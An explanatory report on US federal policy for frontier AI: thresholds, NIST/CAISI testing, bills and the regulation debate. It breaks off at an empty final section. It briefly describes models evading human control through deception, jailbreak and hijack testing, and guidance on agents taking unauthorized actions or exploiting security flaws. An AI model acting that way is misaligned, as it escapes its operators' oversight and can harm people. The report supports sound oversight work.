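# Federal standards and testing for the most advanced AI models: light-touch frameworks versus heavier regulation

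## What is being decided

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The handful of companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. No federal statute in the United States requires them to meet a safety standard or pass a test before they release a model. Congress and the White House are deciding whether one should, and how strict the requirements should be.

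The harms driving the debate are rare and very large. Politicians of both parties name much the same ones: a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, attacks computer networks, or escapes the control of the people running it. They disagree about what the government should do in advance, and proposals range from publishing advice to forbidding developers from releasing a model without government permission.

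### Which models count

Any rule needs a way to pick out the models it covers. Washington has tried three.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers do to produce a model. President Joe Biden used it to set a reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

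A developer can calculate this number before training starts, and nobody has to agree first on what makes a model dangerous. But compute measures the work that goes into training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Biden's order used it as a stand-in for the models it was meant to cover, "dual-use foundation models". These perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control through deception. The 10²⁶ threshold applied only until the Commerce Department had worked out something better.

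Developer size is the second way to draw the line. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, uses it alongside compute. The bill keeps 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model, but most of its duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years. This spares small firms paperwork, but it also exempts a small firm with a dangerous model from most of these duties. The bill would also let a Commerce Department official raise these thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods produced the same abilities with a tenth of the computing, the new models could fall outside the law.

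President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses measured capability instead. A "covered frontier model" is one whose skill at cyber operations passes a threshold on a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The administration does not plan to publish the thresholds, Fortune (2026) reported. Measuring capability gets closest to what people fear, but nobody knows whether the rule applies until the model has been built and properly tested. The result also depends on what the test covers, so a model that is brilliant at biology but mediocre at hacking would not count.

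### Standards, evaluations, audits and licences

These four words turn up in nearly every proposal, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A standard is a written specification of how to measure, build or manage something. It is binding only if a law, a contract or a court makes it so. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, writes standards and guidance for AI but does not regulate AI companies.

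An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. In red-teaming, the best-known kind, testers act as adversaries and try to get harmful or unexpected behaviour from the model.

An audit examines the company, with an outsider checking whether the developer does what a particular document requires. For the yearly compliance audit in Obernolte's bill, that document is the developer's own published safety framework, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak one. The bill tries to close that gap for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. For them, an independent verification organization, a private body approved by the government, would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

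A licence is government permission that a company needs before it can release a model or, in some versions, train it. The word also appears in the FRONTIER Act, which requires licences for verification organizations but not for models.

### From guidance to licensing

Arranged by how much they compel, the options run as follows.

1. Published guidance. An agency writes down good practice, and developers follow it or ignore it. Biden gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines of this sort, including procedures for red-teaming.

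2. Voluntary testing agreements. A developer lets government testers examine its models, often before release, and is free to decline. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

3. Duties to disclose. The law makes a developer tell the government or the public certain things, such as its safety plans, its test results or its serious accidents. It need not require the results to be good.

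4. Compulsory outside audits. The developer must also let an independent party check it, and usually pay for the check.

5. Binding standards. The government settles what counts as adequate safety, and a developer that falls short faces penalties or orders.

6. Power to stop a release. Developers may release models by default, but an official can step in and block a particular one.

7. Licensing. The default flips, and no covered model goes out until the government has approved it.

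The duty to disclose is the first option that compels developers to do anything. Under disclosure and an audit that only checks compliance, the developer still largely decides how safe is safe enough, whereas under binding standards the government decides. Actual bills blur this distinction. Obernolte's, for instance, would have a Commerce official set minimum requirements for the frameworks that developers write. A power to stop a release differs from a licence in who has to act first. An official who can block a release must notice the problem and act in time, while under licensing the developer must wait for approval.

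The steps are ordered by how much they compel a company, not by how much they burden it. A demanding yearly audit might well be more of a burden than a licence that an agency grants in a week. A step also doesn't always include the ones before it, since a government could have the power to stop a model without having written a standard for it to meet.

### Where federal policy stands

As of early December 2026, federal policy relies on guidance and voluntary testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes Trump's June order as an attempt to expand voluntary oversight without introducing licensing. It also says such a scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find problems.

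Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December, which resembles the fourth option on the list. But the promise is voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service also records that the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, although no statute on frontier models defines when the government may do this.

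### How policy got here

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests. The order set no score that a model had to reach, and until NIST finished its guidance, the only test results a company had to report were from tests it had chosen to run.

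The duty lasted less than fifteen months, until Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The administration renamed the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, but the institute went on testing models. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) therefore somewhat overstates the change when it describes the year that followed as a systematic dismantling of Biden's safety efforts. In place of the reporting duty, the administration relied on voluntary standards and emphasized security and American "dominance across many domains", a phrase from the December 2025 order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

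In 2026 the government moved back towards testing, but did not make it compulsory. According to the Miami Herald, Politico reported in May that the White House was considering a rule under which companies might need a "green light" before releasing advanced models. The order Trump signed on 2 June instead invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, and ruled out treating the scheme as authority for mandatory licensing. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord, which Trump called "morally binding", on internal controls and outside audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

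Congress has considered many proposals but has not passed a law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles for a stricter law, while the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and take over in January 2027. Trump keeps his veto, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) points out, so a law that binds developers will need either his signature or two-thirds of each chamber.

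### The three positions

The Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress argue that developers and the government should set standards and run tests by voluntary agreement, because mandates would hold back an industry the United States leads.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, his Democratic partner on the FRONTIER Act, want a law that would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, submit to outside checks and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

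According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell would have NIST write safety standards that frontier models must meet. She would also have government and outside bodies test the models continuously, and independent auditors confirm that they comply.

People move between these camps. Earlier in 2026, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill that would have had NIST's centre develop voluntary testing standards. The September accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its voluntary steps into law.

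## What NIST does and how a voluntary standard can become binding

Each of the three camps has a role in mind for NIST. Cantwell's camp wants it to write standards that developers must meet, which would be unusual for the agency. Congress founded NIST in 1901 to oversee the country's weights and measures, and much of its work still involves measurement, such as running atomic clocks, calibrating instruments and supplying reference samples that laboratories use to check their equipment. NIST cannot fine an AI company or block the release of its model.

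Yet NIST documents that are voluntary when published do end up binding people, because legislatures, government buyers, courts and auditors adopt them and attach consequences.

### How NIST writes its guidance

NIST works in public and rather slowly. Staff typically hold a workshop or ask for written views, publish a draft, take comments for a couple of months and then revise it. More than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the Trump administration now uses in place of "AI".) The report on that workshop came out in November, and much of it concerns guidance that NIST has yet to write or update.

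Two other NIST drafts from 2026 deal with testing. NIST took comments until 31 March on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers how to run standard sets of test questions on language models. The second, open for comment until 6 October, offers organizations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

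The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, coordinates standards work in the United States. Private bodies write most American technical standards, in committees where NIST staff serve as experts alongside engineers sent by companies. A 1995 law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, directs federal agencies to use such standards where practical instead of inventing their own. NIST calls this a "private sector-led approach" and lists testing methods among the areas where AI most urgently needs standards. The approach is biased toward the companies with the most at stake, because they can most easily spare staff to sit on committees and comment on drafts. But those companies also know how their systems work, and a standard written without their input would probably be worse.

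NIST cannot enforce what it writes because Congress has not given it the authority, and in places has deliberately withheld it. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014, which covers NIST's best-known security guidance, confers no regulatory authority on any agency. It also bars federal and state agencies from using information a company gave NIST for that work to regulate the company. The one exception is that the commerce secretary can make certain NIST standards compulsory for federal computer systems.

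The agency's main general document on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which it published in January 2023 at Congress's direction. NIST (2026) says the framework is meant to "better manage risks to individuals, organizations, and society". It divides the work into four parts: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where the system will operate and whom it could hurt), measure (test for those harms) and manage (decide what to do about them). A hospital can use it for a scheduling tool, and OpenAI can use it for its next model. The framework sets no passing score, so a law that only required developers to follow it would let them decide most of what compliance means.

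### Three names for one testing centre

The centre that tests frontier models has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST in November 2023, under Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. It was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for emerging risks.

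In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained, in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would help write guidelines and voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and develop testing methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. Finally, it would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

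The new mission narrowed the centre's focus to "demonstrable risks", and Lutnick's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did not list models that evade human control, a risk named in Biden's order. The centre was also to take the American side in the contest with China and in arguments with foreign regulators, although its work is measurement.

People interpreted the change differently at the time. Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis move from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because the centre was supposed to hold systems to national security standards while freeing innovators from them. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. So far, MacKenzie's view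 has been more accurate on the testing of frontier models, as the centre kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic and has since started working with other companies.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By October the centre was publishing under its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because of the order. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI", but it mentions only "NIST staff" where the 2025 version named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the centre's partner on standards.

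### Testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the centre in 2024, and both have since updated them, a spokesperson told Axios. The centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It can examine a model before release, test it again afterwards and do research with the developer. By that date it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

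Developers frequently give testers versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. The commercial version of a model will normally refuse a question about making a nerve agent, and testers cannot tell from the refusal whether the model could have answered. With the safeguards off, they can see roughly what someone could get from the model by stealing it or by finding a way round its safeguards. They still need to test the commercial version to learn how well those safeguards hold.

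Evaluators from across government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, an interagency group of specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the "unclassified evaluations" in CAISI's mission. This work is separate from the scheme in Trump's June order, in which NIST has only a consulting role.

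CAISI has no control over what happens after a test. NIST describes the agreements as a way to share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and keep the government informed about what models can do. A developer that disliked a finding could release the model anyway. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because CAISI publishes few of its results on American models. Most of the recent evaluations in NIST's list of CAISI updates are of Chinese models.

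### The evaluation of GLM-5.2

One of those Chinese models was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai to test it. CAISI's report is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the release.

The centre used a set of evaluations to place American and Chinese models on a single scale of ability. On this scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task (NIST, 2026). If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91 per cent of the time, and a model 200 points higher about 76 per cent. The scale can be used to compare models released many months apart, and NIST's chart shows 95 per cent confidence intervals around the scores.

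CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. If those were the first American models to reach their levels, Z.ai was about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber ability.

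CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed harder than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreak (persuade to break its rules) or hijack (steer with instructions planted in material it reads during a task). But NIST notes that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, however strong they are. Capability scores therefore matter more than safeguard scores for open-weight models.

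### Recent guidance on incidents and uplift

CAISI's most concrete recent guidance covers what to do when an AI agent misbehaves. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools and limited supervision. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST's CAISI wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. An agent that moved money or contacted outsiders without authorization could qualify, but not if a hacker had tricked it into doing so, because it would then have been following somebody's instructions.

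The ten practices range from preparation to public reporting. Developers should give an agent only the access its task needs, use single-use computing infrastructure where possible, and pay particular attention to channels through which someone or something could copy the model's weights. They should be able to shut an agent down quickly. The three government agencies also tell developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the developers' security. After an incident, developers should notify the people affected, the government and the public.

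All of this is voluntary. The three agencies leave a common way of scoring severity to future work and advise companies to set their own criteria, so for now two developers could reasonably grade the same incident quite differently.

A second document, SP 2400-801, is still a draft. CAISI introduced it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and asked for comments on it on 24 November. Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from a model, such as how much further a novice gets with dangerous laboratory work using the model than using a search engine. Researchers usually measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, which is slower and more expensive than giving the model a set of questions. Comments close on 22 February 2027, weeks after the new Congress convenes, so any bill that cites the document in January will be citing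 a draft.

### How the Cybersecurity Framework gained legal force

These newer documents could follow the path of an older NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework. President Barack Obama ordered it in February 2013, after a cybersecurity bill failed in the Senate, and NIST published it a year later as voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure such as power companies and banks. The current version, from 2024, sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. American companies still have no general legal duty to follow the framework, but it and related NIST documents have gradually gained force through statutes, contracts, legal defences, lawsuits and audits.

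The most direct route is for legislators to name the document in a statute. Florida did this in 2022, when it required its cities and counties to adopt cybersecurity standards consistent with accepted best practices, including the NIST framework. Congress could just as easily require large developers to follow the October incident practices, but it would have to choose which version to require. If the law refers to the latest version, NIST staff in effect change the law each time they revise the document. If it names a fixed version, the requirement could be outdated within a year, given how quickly AI changes.

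The government can also make a voluntary standard binding on its own agencies by order and on its suppliers by contract. In 2017 Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework. The Defense Department writes another NIST document, SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive government information, into its contracts, and contractors report how well they score against it. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110, and a consultant later put the true figure at minus 142. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, and NIST had no part in the penalty beyond writing the document.

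CAISI already has a role in federal procurement. According to NIST, it has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to support procurement-stage evaluations for USAi, a federal platform for AI tools. This route affects only companies that want federal business. Most frontier developers do, but a company can decide that a contract isn't worth the conditions.

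A safe harbour instead rewards companies that comply. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that suffers a data breach has a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conformed to the NIST framework or another recognized one. Ohio's legislators added that they were not setting a minimum standard. Congress adopted a milder version for health data in 2021. Regulators deciding on penalties must consider whether an organization had recognized security practices, such as NIST's, in place for the previous twelve months.

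Texas's 2025 AI law gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with the generative AI edition of NIST's risk framework. Safe harbours like this one give companies a motive to read guidance they might otherwise ignore. But if the guidance is weak, injured people lose a claim and gain little protection in return.

A voluntary standard can matter in a negligence suit without any action by a legislature. The court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and expert recommendations are evidence of what that required, though they do not decide the case. Showing that others in the industry were equally careless does not help the defendant much. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm that they could have heard about by radio. The court held the tug owner liable for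 not having working radios, although few tug companies supplied them. An AI developer could likewise lose a suit even if it followed all of NIST's practices, or win one even if it ignored them.

Still, a detailed checklist is useful to a plaintiff. Lawyers in data-breach suits often list, by code, the Cybersecurity Framework entries they think the company neglected. Many of the October incident practices carry the same codes. The advice to limit an agent's access, for example, is tagged PR.AA-05. If an agent broke into somebody's network, the victim's lawyers could draw on these practices for much of their complaint.

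Finally, a voluntary standard can become binding through auditors, who need criteria to audit against and can take them from a government document instead of writing their own. Federal law requires a yearly independent evaluation of each agency's information security, and the inspectors general who oversee this work use a scoring guide built around the framework's functions, with five maturity levels. This now matters for AI because six developers have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. NIST, NSA and CISA themselves recommend working with independent auditors, but the practices they recommend would need to be more precise before auditors could assess them all. An auditor can check whether a company has a shutdown mechanism, but whether an agent had only the access "necessary" for its task is a matter of opinion.

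A president imposed the framework on federal agencies three years after its publication. Ohio offered its legal defence after four years, and Florida wrote the framework into law after eight. Lawmakers who want the same for frontier models may not want to wait that long, in which case they would have to choose a route deliberately.

### Whether a measurement body should regulate

Lutnick wants CAISI to be where people can find out whether someone has checked a model, and he promised in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

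The best reason to keep testing separate from enforcement is that companies can be frank about problems when the tester cannot punish them for what it finds. They give CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards off. If CAISI could punish them, their lawyers would start to control what it saw. Congress seems to have had the same worry in 2014, when it stopped regulators from using information that companies had shared with NIST. Enforcement might also damage the science, because a regulator that has penalized a company because of a test has a motive to keep defending the test after its own staff have lost faith in it.

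This reasoning is persuasive while access is voluntary. A regulator with a legal right to examine models would depend much less on goodwill, although it would still need some, because it could not demand a document it did not know existed. And CAISI is not disinterested today, because its mission includes securing American "dominance" of international standards and resisting foreign rules, which could tilt its judgement in the industry's favour. Supporters of a larger role for NIST can also point out that CAISI has already tested dozens of models, and that a new regulator would have to build that experience from nothing.

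One agency can write a standard and another enforce it. With SP 800-171, NIST writes the text, the Defense Department puts it into contracts, and the Justice Department pursues false claims of compliance. NIST also accredits private testing laboratories, so it has experience assessing testers without ruling on the products they test. Splitting the work this way would keep NIST out of court but still expose it to political pressure, because companies and campaigners will fight much harder over a draft's wording once fines depend on it.

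### The bills to write CAISI into law

One commerce secretary created CAISI, another rebuilt it, and a third could close it. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job of director within four days. Chris Fall then became director in 2026. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The FRONTIER Act would count a company as a large developer only if it spent a hundred times as much, $1 billion, on AI over three years.

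The House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate bill from Obernolte on 25 June 2026. The bill would establish the centre in statute, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money before the centre could spend it.

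Obernolte called the budget in his own bill "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities. He proposed one amendment to raise it to $100 million a year and another to lift a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher budget, so the disagreement was mostly about when to set the amount. On the same day, the committee approved a bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems.

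In the Senate, S 3952 would also write the centre into law and have it work on voluntary standards. Neither bill would let CAISI block a release or compel a developer to submit a model. Both would make the centre harder to abolish, which should also interest supporters of stricter rules, because a law that depended on CAISI's tests would be vulnerable if a commerce secretary could close the centre.

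## The case for a light touch

People who want federal rules to stay light can still support a stronger CAISI. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that NIST and CAISI should oversee the safety of frontier models and that Congress could give them more authority and money to do it. Thierer and his allies object to heavy duties on developers, especially any law that would require a company to get government approval before releasing a model.

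### What the White House has asked for

The administration set out its own case for a light touch in two documents. One of them, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), said that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. It also gave NIST and CAISI many tasks, nearly all of them measurement and research. These included publishing guidelines so that federal agencies could run their own evaluations, and checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Regulators might eventually use evaluations to apply existing law.

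The White House released its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026. It is a list of recommendations, and CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes it as a call for Congress to act. The White House asked Congress not to create any "new federal rulemaking body" for AI. Existing regulators would handle AI in the sectors they know, and industry would lead on standards.

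The White House did ask for some requirements. Companies whose AI services children are likely to use would have to check users' ages and build in features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It asked for much less on frontier models, saying that national security agencies should have enough technical skill to understand what the models can do and should plan for any dangers in consultation with developers.

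### Who makes the case, and what they would accept

The leading advocate of a light touch in the Senate is Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January. In September 2025 he proposed a "regulatory sandbox" in which AI companies could seek temporary waivers to experiment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025). Cruz also wanted to update the laws on impersonation scams. Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* endorsed his narrow version, though even this proposal made one advocacy group uneasy about where it could lead.

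Many supporters have money at stake, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't make them wrong. Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft embraced Cruz's approach, which would have spared them costs. The technology industry praised the March framework for creating no new agency and for overriding state laws on developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The White House's list of tributes to the Action Plan, kept by the American Presidency Project, includes one from the chip designer Arm, which expected the plan to speed up data centre construction. Thierer cites Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in small firms, on the burden those firms face.

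Supporters also differ over how light the touch should be. Noah's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) attacked President Trump for saying that no regulation was needed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) comes close to Trump's position, supporting new rules only where "existing laws are demonstrated to come up short".

Others accept narrow duties. Thierer said Congress could consider transparency requirements or "tailored liability rules" if they passed a strict cost-benefit test, so he might accept a law that required only the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Kevin Frazier proposed voluntary "kick the tires" testing through CAISI, according to Lawfare. *Reacting to the AI Action Plan*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball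 now works, favours spending on information sharing, oversight and research over sweeping regulation.

### Regulators know too little

A regulator setting a binding safety standard has to know what makes a model dangerous and how to detect it before release. Light-touch advocates doubt that anyone, including the developers, knows this. The White House conceded in the Action Plan that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* gives the example of hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. Developers cannot eliminate hallucination even with full access to their models, so the paper argues that a government certificate would provide "at most a false sense of security".

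The hallucination example doesn't prove much. A licensing test would have to show whether a model can do a few specific things, such as give real help with a nerve agent, rather than predict every answer it gives. Testers can measure that without knowing how the model works inside. The worse problem is a test that misses an ability the model has. If the evidence shows that this happens often, AEI is right, because the certificate would reassure people about a model that ought to worry them.

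Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that AI's worst risks are not too speculative to regulate, because the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks and could do the same for severe AI risks. But regulators can't learn from the price of a disaster which rule would prevent it. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also found several reasons to think that a drug-style approval system, crudely applied, would fit frontier AI badly.

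Officials' inability to tell dangerous models from safe ones is a strong argument against binding standards and licensing, but a weak one against a duty to disclose. The obvious response to that ignorance is to ask for more information.

### Rules written too early

Even a well-informed rule can go out of date. In 2026, a scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute compared people who presume to know where AI is headed with people who presumed in 1996 to know where the internet was headed. As an example of the damage, the scholar cited the GDPR, the European data protection law, which at first kept companies from launching some AI products in Europe. The European Union adopted that law in 2016, years before the current chatbots. The delays could be short, though. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU in July 2023, about two months after it opened to most of the world.

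There is a good American example in the bills themselves: Biden's stopgap compute threshold of 2023 is still in the FRONTIER Act.

Congress legislated for the internet in a 1996 telecommunications law, which complicates Thierer's frequent claim that Congress let the internet be "born free". Thierer cites that law with approval. One part restricted indecent material online, and the Supreme Court struck down most of that part a year later. Another part, Section 230, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and is still in force. The indecency rules support the warning about legislating early, but Section 230 suggests that early protection for an industry can be as hard to undo as early restrictions on it.

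Congress can write the goal into law and leave the methods to an agency that can revise them. The law could, for example, refer to the latest version of a NIST document. Whether this works depends on how quickly the agency moves. NIST's draft on uplift has a three-month comment period, which is a long time in AI.

### Fixed costs and small firms

Thierer quotes Jennifer Pahlka, who works on government reform, as saying that "paperwork favors the powerful". Some compliance costs are about the same for a small company as for a large one. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, for example, it would take 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million.

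An article in the newsletter run by Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, applies the same reasoning to government approval. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that large firms can hire lawyers and lobbyists and survive a delayed launch, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. The title refers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it.

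Lawmakers can answer this argument by exempting small firms. The FRONTIER Act puts most of its duties on large developers only, so a university laboratory would be exempt from nearly all of them. Under a law like that, the fixed costs fall on the incumbents, and their smaller rivals gain a slight advantage. The argument is much stronger against a licence that every capable model would need. It also applies to differing state laws, which were Thierer's main subject in that testimony.

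### Who writes the rules

Critics also suspect that the largest developers want regulation because they expect to shape it. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) makes this charge in its title.

The companies have given their critics plenty to cite. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that Congress should create an agency to license powerful models. In June 2026 OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework*. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that it came out in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders and alongside a draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan. In October a draft bill from Anthropic leaked to the press. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then confirmed that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices, according to Mowshowitz (2026)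 in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Some suspect that Anthropic could benefit even from government action against it. In June, the Commerce Department restricted access to two of the company's models. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (Chilson and Thierer, 2026) suggests that this might advance the company's strategy, because the government set a precedent for blocking a model and requiring a licence. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* makes a similar case, noting that the company had long asked for "authority with teeth" to stop unsafe models. This is speculation about motives, and such a strategy would be expensive because the company would lose access to customers.

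People who want more regulation also worry about capture. Noah, writing in the left-leaning New Republic, wants the government to regulate but not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who often writes about AI risk, thought the terms of Anthropic's draft were bad but didn't conclude that there should be no rules.

The reply to the capture argument is that companies lobby for weak rules at least as readily as for rules that hurt their rivals. OpenAI backed Cruz's light-touch approach nine months before it published its blueprint. If Congress leaves standards to industry, the same companies will help write them. The risk of capture is a good reason to check who would bear the cost of each clause in a bill, but it does not determine how strict the bill should be.

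### The cost of delay

Regulators are blamed for approving a dangerous product but usually not for delaying a good one, because the people it would have helped never find out. Light-touch advocates want Congress to consider those people too. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* lists what they could lose, including help with reading medical scans, flagging rare diseases and finding flaws in software. A new drug treats a few conditions, but people use a frontier model for almost everything, so "a delayed model could slow or stop progress across the entire economy".

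If a new model is delayed by a month, people still have the previous one. They lose a month of the difference in value between the two, which could be a large sum but is far less than the whole value of AI. The loss also depends on how soon anyone could have used the improvement. If a hospital takes two years to adopt a new system, a month at the start matters little. A drawn-out approval process would matter more, as would a delay to a model that defenders needed to fix their software.

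Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, reply that many Americans do not trust AI, and that legislation would restore the trust the technology needs to flourish. The White House partly agrees. In the Action Plan, it blamed slow adoption partly on distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", as well as on complex regulation. Nobody can determine from theory alone whether the gain in adoption from a law would outweigh the delay to releases. In any case, the argument about delay applies mainly to rules that hold up a release, and a company can publish a safety plan without postponing one.

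### What existing law already covers

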